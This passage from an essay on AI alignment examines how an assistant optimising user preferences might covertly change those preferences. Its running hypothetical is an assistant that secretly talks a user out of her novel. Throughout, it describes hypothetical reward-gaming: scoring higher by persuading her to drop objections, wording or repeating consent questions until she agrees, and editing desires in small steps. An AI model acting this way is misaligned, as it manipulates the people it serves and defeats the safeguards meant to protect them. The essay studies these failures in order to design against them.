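Mira's assistant didn't edit her ambition because she objected to losing it, but the assistant can try to change her objection first. Ashton and Franklin concede that their own scheme has this loophole.

In the earlier example, the assistant could score higher by doing this. Helping Mira write scored 5.8, and editing scored 9 − w, where w was the weight of her objection. If w is 5, editing scores 4, so the assistant helps her write. Now suppose it can persuade her that ambitions naturally come and go, which lowers w to 1 but takes effort that subtracts 1 point. Persuading her and then editing scores 9 − 1 − 1 = 7, so the assistant does that instead.

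The assistant could also change Mira's desires in small steps. She might agree to care slightly less about the book, then to mind slightly less about caring less, and so on. She could approve each step at the time, even though she would have rejected the whole sequence at the start.

Asking people about their meta-preferences can influence their answers. To show that self-control problems are common, Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had one, and 70 percent said they did. Sugden pointed out that the question began by telling them that many people believe they have such a problem, which is a classic nudge. He suggested looking instead at how many people use tools to restrain themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers were using a "panic button" to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week.

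### Fixing the standard at an early date

The obvious way to prevent this particular trick is to record Mira's meta-preferences before the assistant starts work and use that record from then on. Her objection would keep its weight of 5 even if she later changed her mind. Persuading her and then editing her desires would score 9 − 5 − 1 = 3, so the assistant would go back to helping with the book.

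It shares the weaknesses of initial reward, though, including lock-in, the preservation of a person's present preferences against changes she might rightly have made. Suppose the record dates from a time when Bob was already a conspiracy theorist. The best policy by this standard is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and, if he recovers, to convert him again over his objections. In a more ordinary example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when his therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them.

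Updating the record every year may not fix this, because a person whose preferences the system has preserved could reaffirm them each time. A system that plans beyond the next update would also have a reason to change her before that update. Updating less often would give the system fewer chances to shape the standard, but it would keep people tied to old opinions for longer.

Ammann, whose work on legitimate value change Carroll and colleagues cite, argues that lock-in can be a real harm. A defender might object that leaving someone as she is does her no injury, so lock-in is at worst a missed opportunity. But Ammann argues that a society that arbitrarily stopped people from taking up pursuits that might change their values would be authoritarian, because it would deny them a say in who they become. People who want this freedom for themselves also have reason to want it for everyone. Ammann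 also draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that we have often been wrong about what is valuable, so we should protect our ability to change our minds.

A system can obstruct such changes without forbidding anything. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of "value collapse", in which an explicit measure of what people value narrows what they notice. Once a school sums up learning in a grade average, its students and teachers pay less attention to curiosity and wisdom, which the average leaves out, so they are less likely to discover that the measure was wrong. In Ammann's example, George asks an AI assistant for help choosing a new hobby. If the assistant picks whatever best fits his existing values, he is less likely to come across anything that would give him new ones.

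This seems a strong objection to freezing everything Mira wants, but a weaker one to freezing only a few high-level meta-preferences. She could freeze her wish to choose her own ambitions and let the ambitions change. Some people think that a person's deepest values are exactly those she would never want to lose, and that everything else may change to serve them. But people rarely rank their values so neatly, and the assistant would have to decide which of Mira's values were deepest.

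Meta-preferences may also be bad. Imagine a gay teenager in a hostile town who wishes he were not attracted to men. This meta-preference is sincere and strong, but it ought to change. An assistant that permanently adopted his wishes from that year as its standard would keep treating his attraction as something to weaken, perhaps long after he had moved away and fallen in love.

A critic of Armstrong's plan to synthesise people's preferences wrote that many people seem to have terrible meta-preferences. Different people's meta-preferences would also lead to conflicting results, which can't all be right if there are moral truths. The critic feared that such a scheme would lock in people's values before anyone had worked out how to do moral philosophy properly. Armstrong doubts that there are moral truths of this kind, but he replied that where someone's meta-preferences were terrible, he would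 give more weight to their lower-level preferences. He added that he was working on how to handle meta-preferences that people held confidently but in ignorance.

Discounting meta-preferences that rest on ignorance gives the right answer for the teenager. But it weakens the protection that fixing the standard was supposed to provide. Mira's wish to keep her ambition is also a meta-preference, and an assistant could discount it on the grounds that she doesn't know how few first novels find a publisher.

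## Preferences about how one's desires change

If Mira's assistant talks her out of her novel and she is content afterwards, many ways of scoring the result will count her contentment in the assistant's favour. The main proposal for avoiding this is to judge how her desires were changed as well as the result. Mira can then have a complaint about the method even if she likes the result.

Franklin and colleagues build this complaint into the idea of a preference-change preference. They accept learning and deliberate work on one's own character as ways to acquire a preference, but not manipulation or induced addiction. A system that considers only what a smoker wants now, and whether she approves of it, can't distinguish between changing her desire through counselling and changing it by drugging her coffee.

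Franklin and colleagues draw on advice for people who design nudges to say which methods are acceptable. That advice includes avoiding influence that bypasses a person's capacity for reflective choice, avoiding "sludge", such as needless friction that discourages people from doing what is good for them, and helping people reach their existing goals without changing those goals. They conclude that people have strong reason to prefer methods that serve their interests, help them towards their goals and aren't manipulative.

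These rules come from experts, though, and other people may not share them. The last one would be a problem for anyone who wants new goals, such as the lawyer who wishes she cared less about the law.

Friction can influence what people want without any persuasion, because people tend to prefer activities they find easy. An assistant that makes writing easier for Mira may strengthen her wish to write, and one that keeps losing her notes may weaken it.

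### Penalising the method

In the earlier calculation, the objective subtracted w points whenever the assistant tried to change Mira's desires unasked. A preference-change preference lets the penalty depend on the method. Suppose the assistant could also talk to Mira openly about whether she still wants to write, telling her what it thinks and why, and she could end the conversation at any time. Say this has a 30 percent chance of ending her conflict and lowers the score by 0.5 points. Without a penalty for trying to change her desires, it scores 0.3 × 10 − 0.5 = 2.5.

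| Approach | Penalty of 10 for any attempt to change her desires | Penalty of 10 for hidden attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Help her write | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Discourage her secretly | −1 | −1 |
| Talk openly about giving up | −7.5 | 2.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The assistant starts by helping her under either rule. Once she gets stuck and it can no longer help, the general penalty leads it to do nothing and leave her to struggle. Under the penalty on hidden methods, it instead raises the subject openly, as a good friend might after watching her suffer for a year.

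Penalizing hidden methods of changing someone's desires can stop an AI system from editing them secretly without also stopping it from having a frank conversation. But the penalty gives the system a reason to find any effective method that it misses. How well the penalty works therefore depends on how "hidden" is defined, and methods that aren't hidden may also cause problems.

### Choosing the change and being able to stop it

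In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Ammann argues for a more general criterion, that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The legitimacy of a change depends only on how it came about, not on whether the new values are good. Political philosophers use the term in the same way when they ask whether a government holds power legitimately.

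In her examples, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something. He listens closely for several weeks, struggling at first, and comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Both end up loving jazz, so the taste itself can't be what bothers us about Elsa's case.

According to Ammann, Daniel's change is legitimate because he determined the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then undermined her ability to determine the process or change its course. Daniel doesn't need to know in advance what he will come to value for the change to be legitimate. Ammann borrows from the philosopher Agnes Callard the idea that a person can act on a partial, indirect grasp of something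 good.

Mira's assistant fails on both counts. She didn't choose to lose interest in writing, and she couldn't stop a process she didn't know about. The assistant would have done better to suggest that she try a month without writing and see whether she missed it.

But Mira is more like Ammann's third character, Finley, than like Elsa. Finley's recommender system shows so many jazz videos that Finley becomes obsessed with jazz. Finley had no earlier inkling of its appeal, and the company presumably wanted revenue. Still, nobody drugged Finley, who could have closed the app. Ammann finds this case partly legitimate and partly not. That mixed judgment is awkward for designers, because most influence by AI assistants will probably look more like Finley's recommender than Elsa's cult.

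Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education. Those will be hard tests, since a small child can't redirect most of what shapes her values, yet we don't usually consider them illegitimate.

### Sour grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster came to the problem through utilitarianism. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, he discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If all that matters is satisfying wants, the fox loses nothing when the grapes are kept from him, because he no longer wants them. Elster thinks it is hard to justify who gets the grapes by appealing to the fox's preferences, since the fox stopped wanting the grapes only when he was convinced he couldn't have them, and for that reason.

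Mira's assistant deliberately causes the kind of change in desire that happened to the fox by accident. It convinces her that the novel is out of reach, her wish for it fades, and the assistant then cites her lack of interest as evidence that she has lost nothing. Her case is worse than the fox's in one respect, because the grapes really were out of reach and the novel was not.

People also adjust their wants to their circumstances through what Elster calls character planning, which he approves of. Someone recognises the limits on her options and deliberately shapes her aims to fit them. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) explains that Elster thought character planning usually works by raising one's opinion of what is available, while sour grapes usually works by lowering one's opinion of what isn't. Sour grapes also tends to go further than it needs to. If Mira planned her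 character, she might learn to love writing short stories on Sundays, whereas sour grapes would lead her to decide that novels are overrated.

Elster had trouble saying exactly how sour grapes differ from character planning. One of his formulations is that drives shape the preference in sour grapes, while meta-preferences shape it in character planning. This distinction doesn't work for a system that serves meta-preferences. The assistant secretly removed Mira's ambition because she had a meta-preference for less conflict, so by this formulation the edit could count as character planning.

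Colburn rejects the formulation for a related reason, using an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman raised to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wants to be free of such disobedient desires, and she unconsciously suppresses her reluctance. Her meta-preference shaped her desires, yet she hardly seems to be governing herself. The meta-preference may be a case of sour grapes, formed because her society offers an independent woman so little.

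Colburn instead proposes a test for covert influence. An influence is covert if it explains someone's preference only as long as that explanation is hidden from her. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and people leave wanting some. They will think they want it because ice cream is nice. If they later learn about the frames and still want ice cream, they have either found a reason of their own or begun to regard the desire as an unwelcome craving.

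The word "has" matters because Colburn is concerned with influences that wouldn't work if we noticed them. We form most of our preferences without noticing, and he doesn't condemn desires like hunger for that. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp, who imagined an advertisement that secretly links a brand of cosmetics to the buyer's desire for adventure. If the advertiser stated the link openly, it would sound ridiculous and sell nothing.

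The assistant's remarks about publishers fit this pattern, even if each one is true. If it had told Mira, "I'm going to bring up rejection rates every week until you stop wanting to write," she would probably have laughed or uninstalled it.

However, influence can also be overt. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) note in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that a guilt trip can manipulate someone who is fully aware of it. If the assistant sighed audibly whenever Mira opened her manuscript, its influence would be overt. Colburn claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence and leaves open whether it is sufficient.

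Bovens's *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) draws the line elsewhere, arguing that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes doesn't. This would be a dangerous test for AI. An assistant that clumsily removed Mira's ambition might leave attitudes that no longer fit, such as a lingering admiration for novelists, but a more capable one would remove those too. In a note to *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman makes the general point that manipulation can produce perfectly coherent desires, and even a perfectly coherent life.

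### Would she have resisted?

Christman wanted a test of autonomy that refers to the person's own view of how her desire arose. In *History and Personal Autonomy*, Mele (1993) quotes the test's three conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. The first is that she did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. The second is that her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. The third is that her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

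This fits Mira's case well. She would have resisted if she had noticed what the assistant was doing, so her new indifference to writing isn't autonomous. It also allows for differences between people. Another writer might have noticed and let the assistant continue, perhaps because she had been looking for an excuse to quit.

The difficulty is that irrelevant accidents can affect what someone "would have" done in a hypothetical situation, as Christman (1993) concedes in *Defending Historical Autonomy*. If Mira had discovered the plan on the evening she deleted a chapter, she might have let it continue. A designer would therefore have to specify when the hypothetical discovery takes place.

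Christman later changed the test. The 2009 version, which Quante (2012) quotes in *Autonomous by default*, is about a person's basic values and commitments. She is autonomous if she would not feel alienated from a value after reflecting at length, under various conditions and without distortion, on how it came about. Feeling alienated here means being unable to accept the value as part of her life story.

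This seemingly small change could reverse the verdict on Mira. The first version depends on whether she would have resisted while her ambition was fading, and the second on whether she can live with the result now that she knows the history. The edited Mira might say, "I used to want to write, an app talked me out of it, and I'm happier." She sounds perhaps annoyed but not alienated. Quante similarly argues that Christman wavers between ruling out any alienation and ruling out only deep alienation, and that the second, more plausible reading makes the test too weak.

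Christman could reply that the assistant's work still distorts her reflection. But if it made its last discouraging remark a year ago, the only possible distortion left is the change in her values, and the test was supposed to determine whether to trust those changed values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the wider version of this problem. Manipulation can distort a person's judgements about her desires as easily as the desires themselves, so each judgement seems to need a further one to validate it.

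### Where the tests disagree

The table applies the tests to four ways Mira's desires might change. The philosophers might dispute some of the resulting verdicts.

| What happens | Ammann: could she steer it? | Colburn: was it covert? | Christman 1991: would she have resisted? | Christman 2009: is she alienated from the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant secretly talks her out of the novel | Fails | Fails | Fails | May pass |
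| She asks to want less television, and it secretly recommends dull programmes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Probably passes |
| She knowingly takes a treatment that removes her wish to write and can't be stopped halfway | Doubtful | Passes | Passes | Probably passes |
| She hears the odds, takes a month off writing and finds she doesn't miss it | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The tests all give the same result for the last case, and the two secret cases fail every test except the 2009 version. This is encouraging, because a designer might be able to ban secret discouragement without first settling the philosophy. The 2009 test differs because it takes the changed person's view into account. It therefore has the same weakness as final reward, since a thorough enough edit will make the person approve of it.

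The other views disagree about the treatment that can't be stopped halfway. For Colburn and Christman's earlier work, it is enough that the person knew what the treatment involved when she started it. Ammann also cares whether she can change course partway through.

### Good changes by bad routes

In the discussion of Ammann's argument, one commenter compared this kind of case to a rope bridge on which it would be dangerous to stop in the middle. If someone endorses a change now, and a wiser, better-informed version of her would too, the change might be acceptable even if she can't turn back partway. The commenter suggested separating legitimacy, which would depend only on the process, from acceptability, which would also depend on the person's opinion.

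Ammann saw the appeal of the example and accepted that her criterion is unambitious and would sometimes forbid good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button somehow let each person back out. But she doubted that there is a single wiser self to consult, or that we could find out what it would accept. She also thought that giving up on legitimacy risked much worse outcomes.

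Christman's objection is more radical. In another note to the 1991 paper, he writes that for any process thought to destroy autonomy, he can imagine a person who would autonomously want her choices formed that way. For instance, someone might ask a hypnotist to make her love running and be no less self-governing for it. If he is right, banning a fixed list of methods will always wrong somebody, which is a reason to learn each person's preferences about how their preferences change instead.

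Other philosophers doubt that origins matter so much. *Autonomy and History* discusses Mikhail Valdman's view that a desire becomes one's own when one deliberately decides that it is worth keeping and acting on, wherever it came from. The paper finds even this too demanding, because many of the desires we regard as our own have no respectable origins and we never made such a decision about them. Few people, for example, came to support their football team for good reasons. Preferences that people have scaled down to fit their circumstances also count for something, and Breakey writes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators are willing to dismiss them entirely.

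These objections are strong when applied to how Mira should be treated afterwards. If she has lost her ambition and is happy, nobody should restore it by force on the grounds that she lost it improperly. But the objections matter less when deciding what to reward the assistant for. Christman imagines loving being able to play the piano while hating the methods of the crotchety teacher who made it possible. The pupil can keep playing without recommending the teacher. Likewise, Mira can keep her contentment without the assistant being rewarded for it. Withholding the reward would lose some good changes, as Ammann admits, but it would remove the assistant's reason to make bad ones and hope that people come to accept them.

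### What people say they accept

Surveys can test whether people hold preferences of this kind. In an American survey published in 2016, Sunstein asked about various government nudges, including a rule requiring cinemas to show subliminal adverts against smoking and overeating. About 40 percent of respondents approved of the rule. He and the behavioural economist Lucia Reisch later put a similar question to people in six European countries, and majorities in most of them rejected it. Calorie labels, which have much the same purpose but work openly, were far more popular.

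So the method does matter to people, but surprisingly many Americans accepted a technique that philosophers use as their standard example of wrongful influence. Perhaps they cared more about the aim, or hadn't thought much about what "subliminal" means. A designer can't assume that everyone shares the experts' rules. The surveys asked about public health campaigns, and someone who would accept a hidden advert against overeating may feel very differently about a private assistant that tries to change her ambitions.

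### How current rules describe the process

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which bans certain AI practices, puts part of this into law. As Franklin and colleagues reported in 2022, the first draft covered subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm. The European Parliament's 2023 version added purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the adopted article, which has applied since February 2025, keeps that addition. It covers systems whose aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the system also leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

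The European Commission's guidelines, published the same month, distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion largely by whether the influence is transparent and respects the person's autonomy. They also acknowledge that a system may learn manipulative techniques nobody designed into it. This matters for desire editing because Mira's assistant would have learned its method while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal.

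Even so, the ban probably wouldn't protect Mira. She made a decision she would not otherwise have made, and the assistant arguably impaired her ability to make an informed one. But a regulator would have to find that giving up an unfinished novel was a significant harm, and Mira would testify that she felt fine.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman had argued for a broader ban. They pointed out that a law about behaviour can miss a system that distorts someone's preferences now and changes what she does only much later. They wanted the Act to cover the distortion of preferences directly, and to treat a decision as informed only if the person understood the AI's influence on it. The adopted article still refers to behaviour.

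AI companies' own rules cover everyday influence in more detail, although they describe how the companies want their models to behave, not how the models actually behave. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an early version of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Taken literally, this would rule out a frank conversation as well as a secret campaign. By the time OpenAI published *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the aim was closer to a rule about how models influence people: they should help users make their own best decisions, as "a high-integrity human assistant" would, and avoid steering them with an agenda.

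The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

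One of its examples is close to Alice's problem with fast food. As Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes it, a user has asked ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate cake. ChatGPT should ask one simple question, then place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask. It should also help someone think before sending an angry email they might regret, but it must not treat its prediction of their decision as their actual decision.

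Asking Alice to confirm is a sensible compromise between her two requests. The assistant pauses because of the earlier request, then follows the later one if she confirms it. But her answer shows only whether she wants the cake now. If the assistant had spent the previous month soothing her worries about health, she would confirm every time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The chocolate cake example seems open to that complaint, because one cake is a small exception and nobody has tampered with Alice's tastes.

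Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, comes closer to the tests philosophers have proposed. It tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. It also treats any influence Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. This is similar to Colburn's test, except that the influencer applies it. The constitution also tells Claude to consider whether people who rely on it would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who wants working code may be happy never to learn programming, unless they have said they want to learn.

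A test of endorsement on reflection needs to specify when the reflection happens, because once Mira has been edited, she might endorse the edit however long she reflects on it. The disclosure test handles this case better because it requires the assistant to have been willing to tell her about the edit while she could still object.

Franklin and colleagues raise another difficulty for any appeal to reflection. The usual conditions for trusting a person's judgement, such as calm, full information and plenty of time, are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional and caught up in events. Someone who decided in a rush of feeling to write a novel may not want a calm, well-informed version of herself to review the decision.

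### Norms for an assistant

All of these rules could be written into the assistant's objective as facts about what Mira wants, but the assistant might then do better on that objective by first persuading her to mind secret influence less. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI assistant should instead take its limits from the norms that suit its role, as we expect a good human assistant to do, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those norms.

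They argue in part that preferences can't determine what a system should do when those preferences change. If someone changes her mind because she has learned a fact, an assistant can reasonably serve the better-informed preference. But if she takes up a new way of life or simply drifts, neither her old values nor her new ones are better informed. So something other than her preferences has to determine how the assistant should behave in the meantime.

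They say a good assistant would not assume that it knows what a person values, or that what she wants in one setting carries over to another. When she faces a hard choice, it would help her make an informed decision without trying to optimise her life or pretending to know which option is best. It would let her values grow through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. It would also respect other people's interests, and might refuse to help her harm someone.

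An assistant like this might ask Mira what the novel meant to her, help her find an hour to write, and tell her about rejection rates if she asked. It would not try to end her conflict by whichever method scored highest. If she lost interest, it would not count that as a success or try to talk her back into writing.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already have much of what they need to train such systems. When people compare a chatbot's answers during training, they usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless rather than whether it satisfies their own desires, so their ratings are evidence about those standards. On this view, developers could collect judgements about good assistance in the same way, including which kinds of influence are acceptable.

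The norms would protect Mira because persuading her to drop her objection would no longer make secret influence permissible. Similarly, a doctor who shares a patient's secrets still breaches confidentiality, even after persuading the patient not to mind. The norms would also protect her after an edit, when she no longer had any complaint.

But the proposal doesn't settle the earlier disagreements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want assistants to support only "normatively acceptable" forms of value change, and they cite Ammann for what that means, so someone still has to decide what to do about Finley. Norms that suit most people will also frustrate Christman's unusual person, who does want a hypnotist. And raters can reward the wrong behaviour if they don't notice the influence. A rater who sees only one conversation might give high marks to a kind, truthful remark about how few first novels find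 a publisher, without knowing that it was the twentieth such remark.

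## Asking permission before changing a desire

Norms for assistants have to suit most people, but people disagree about which kinds of influence they accept. An assistant could ask instead of guessing. Before doing anything likely to weaken Mira's wish to write, it would tell her about that likely effect and go ahead only if she agreed.

Ashton and Franklin propose asking permission in recommender systems and call it preference-change consent. Before showing an item, the system predicts how it would change the user's preferences, tells her, and asks whether she is comfortable with the change. Permission matters to them because they think people can be manipulated openly, and that manipulation differs from self-development partly because the target hasn't agreed to it. So telling Mira about a plan to change her would not be enough.

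They don't explain how a system would make the prediction. Their everyday comparison is film classification, which doesn't require predicting how a film will affect anyone. A rating describes what a film contains, and people who know how they react to violence can use it to avoid that reaction. This works because they have seen violent films before. Mira has never lived with an assistant that mentions rejection rates every week, and no single remark would seem to need a warning. The assistant would also be rating itself, whereas in many countries the people who rate films don't sell the tickets.

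Ashton and Franklin also suggest that a system show users its current estimate of their preferences, for instance by listing the films they watched that led to a new recommendation. If it has inferred a taste for 1970s musicals, the user can say whether that is right. If she says no, the system treats the viewing as an anomaly rather than a drastic change in her taste. For Mira, this would be most useful early on. If the assistant told her in February that it had inferred she cared less about the book, she could object, but a year later she would probably agree.

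### Who writes the question

An assistant could ask Mira's permission for the same plan with "Would you like to stop feeling guilty about the book?" or "May I try to make you stop wanting to write?" If it scored higher when she agreed, it would soon learn which wording got her to agree more often, and it would learn to ask on evenings when she had just deleted a chapter.

An assistant can get the answer it wants even to a fair question by asking often enough. Suppose Mira has a 20 percent chance of saying yes in any given month, depending on her mood. If the assistant asks every month and counts a single yes as consent, the chance that she consents within a year is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93 percent, even though she would refuse four times out of five.

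Most of these problems can be fixed. Someone other than the assistant can write the question, choose when to ask it and decide how long a refusal lasts. That person can also ask the question in two opposite ways and accept a yes only if the answers agree. Thomas, the patient who would follow whichever advice his doctor emphasised, would rightly fail that test. But even a neutral question doesn't remove the influence of what the assistant has told Mira over the previous six weeks, so the questioner has to review those conversations or ask Mira before they begin.

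### Agreeing to an unfamiliar desire

Even if the question is fair and Mira wants to answer it honestly, she may have no idea what it would be like not to want to write. L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* made this problem famous. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach us something we could not have learned without having them and also change what we care about. Paul's fanciful example is becoming a vampire. All the vampires say it is wonderful, but a human can't imagine being one, and the vampires are judging by tastes they acquired when they turned. Mira would be in much the same position if the assistant introduced her to a hundred contented people who used to want to write novels.

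If consent required knowing what the new life is like, nobody could consent to having a child. Paul suggests that people can choose whether to discover who they would become. That suits Ashton, or Franklin, who wants to like mushrooms and can look forward to finding out what that is like. It suits Mira less well, because she asked only for some peace.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied that we can treat ignorance of our future tastes like other uncertainty. Mira can't imagine losing her ambition, but she can estimate from what happened to other people how likely she is to be content, indifferent or sorry. To handle disagreement between earlier and later selves, Pettigrew proposed in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that we score each option by a weighted average of how our past, present and future selves value it. He left people considerable freedom to choose the weights.

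Suppose we count only the ratings of Mira's present and future selves, and both would rate a life of writing at 6. Her present self rates a life without the ambition at 2, but her future self, having lost it, would rate that life at 9. If the two selves have equal weight, giving up the ambition scores 5.5, so she should keep writing. If her future self gets 60 percent of the weight, giving it up scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.2, so she should let the ambition go.

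This seems a reasonable way for Mira to think about her own life, and it shows that she can consent without knowing what the new desire feels like. But it would be a poor formula for the assistant to use. If the assistant could make the later Mira so pleased that she rated her life at 14, giving up would score 8 even with equal weights. Mira's estimate also depends on hearing from people who regret giving up as well as those who don't, so the assistant shouldn't choose the hundred witnesses.

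### Changes too small to ask about

A system can't ask about everything, so a consent rule needs a threshold. Suppose the assistant must ask before any step that would weaken a desire by more than 5 percent. It could weaken Mira's wish to write by 4 percent a week without asking, and after a year only 12 percent of the wish would remain.

Lowering the threshold for asking permission produces too many requests. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) discusses an invented patient called Cora, whose brain implant detects depression and adjusts its own stimulation. The implant might treat the sadness she ought to feel at a funeral. Richter thinks such a device should ask the user before it stimulates her brain, but concedes that this seems impractical if it has to ask several times a day. Cora would probably stop reading the requests carefully, as many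 people do with cookie banners.

A better rule would measure the total change since an agreed starting point. If the assistant had to ask once Mira's wish had fallen by 10 percent from its January level, the weekly 4 percent drop would trigger a question in the third week. Ordinary drift would trigger questions too, but that does little harm, because asking doesn't forbid the change and she can say she has lost interest. Nobody can measure a desire that precisely, but a cruder version would still help. Every few months, somebody could show Mira what she wrote in January about why the book mattered and ask whether she is happy with how her feelings have changed.

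### Agreeing in advance to almost anything

Mira could give permission once, instead of each time, by saying "I want to believe whatever convinces me." If an assistant can convince her of most things, this wish permits it to make her believe them, even though it sounds like ordinary open-mindedness. Armstrong put limits on conditional wishes like this for that reason.

Refusing all advance consent would go too far, though, because people have good reasons to bind themselves in advance. Psychiatry has a narrow form of advance consent called a self-binding directive, in which someone whose illness comes and goes instructs clinicians to treat her during a future episode even if she refuses treatment at the time.

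Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a 2017 survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. Of 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77 percent thought self-binding directives were a good idea and 10 percent did not. The researchers then studied the written reasons of 565 people, 82 percent of whom were in favour. Of these supporters, 89 percent said illness distorted their thinking. Of the 65 people who rejected the idea, 26 said their thinking when unwell was still valid. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another enjoyed being manic, got important things done in that state and did not expect to convince a psychiatrist of it.

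The survey probably overstates support, because the response rate was under 6 percent and the question began with the statement that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea. Gergel and colleagues say they chose that wording to encourage critical thinking, but Sugden objected to a very similar opening in Sunstein's question about self-control.

The legal details of self-binding directives are more useful to designers than the percentages. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) compared research from Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and found explicit legal provisions only in the Netherlands. There, an independent doctor must assess whether the person can make the decision. The directive must describe the circumstances that call for treatment, the treatment itself, its maximum length and the conditions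 for stopping it. A meta-preference such as "I want to believe whatever convinces me" doesn't specify when an AI system may act on it, what the system may do, for how long, or when it must stop.

Directives are hard to use even so. van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven Dutch people who had one, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Most approved of directives, as expected from people who had chosen to work with them, but very few Dutch patients have completed one since the law first allowed it in 2008. Interviewees said that a crisis can develop within days, while legal approval takes much longer. It can also be hard to tell when a directive applies. One participant's sister phoned to warn that things were going badly. The staff replied that they had seen the participant the day before and noticed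 nothing wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right.

An assistant could fairly easily copy the directives' practice of specifying the circumstances, method and duration. The justification for the directives applies less well to desire editing. Many survey respondents had been through severe episodes and recovered, so they could compare the two states and revise the directive afterwards. Mira has never lost an ambition this way, and if she did, she might not get it back. The directives also protect a person's settled wishes from a temporary change, whereas permission for desire editing would authorise a lasting one. The closest parallel is therefore a defensive instruction, such as Mira telling the assistant to wait a month before doing anything if she ever asks for help giving up the book. Alice's instruction about fast food was a simple example.

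### When nobody wants to withdraw

A consent form should allow people to change their minds. But if Mira lets the assistant weaken her wish to write, she will have less and less reason to stop it as the process works, and by the end she won't want to withdraw even though she still can.

Something like this happens in deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease and some severe psychiatric disorders. Surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses into the brain. Doctors can adjust the stimulation or switch it off, which makes it possible to compare what the same person wants with and without it.

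*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a 59-year-old man who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) for 46 years. His favourite band had been the Rolling Stones for decades. About six months after surgery for deep brain stimulation, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and from then on he listened almost exclusively to Johnny Cash. Whenever the stimulators ran down, he went back to his old favourites without noticing. This is a single case, and Mantione and colleagues consider whether his new confidence might partly explain the new taste. It still shows a gap in any consent rule, because he had agreed to treatment for OCD and nobody could have asked him beforehand about a change in his taste in music.

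The same man apparently appears as "Adrian" in a larger study. In *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 people with OCD between 6 and 91 months after their operations. Thirteen felt more like themselves, four felt unchanged and one felt less like herself. Adrian was delighted to have become open and spontaneous. His wife was glad he suffered less, but felt he was not the man she had married. He talked to strangers in shops and missed the signs that he was annoying people. When the couple tried other settings, his compulsions came back at once.

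The proportions mean little, because the researchers chose participants for variety and interviewed them only after treatment. The study is more informative about whether patients can judge such changes, and sometimes they can. One woman found that stimulation had raised her sex drive until it no longer felt like her own. She told her therapist, who changed the settings, and she felt like herself again. Other changes may keep patients from noticing them. De Haan and colleagues cite a study of 40 Parkinson's patients. Three months after surgery, relatives reported that the patients had become more impulsive and less thoughtful, but the patients reported no such change. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, an earlier paper on the same 18 people with OCD, lists a more careless attitude among the effects, and someone who has become more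 careless is less likely to worry about the change.

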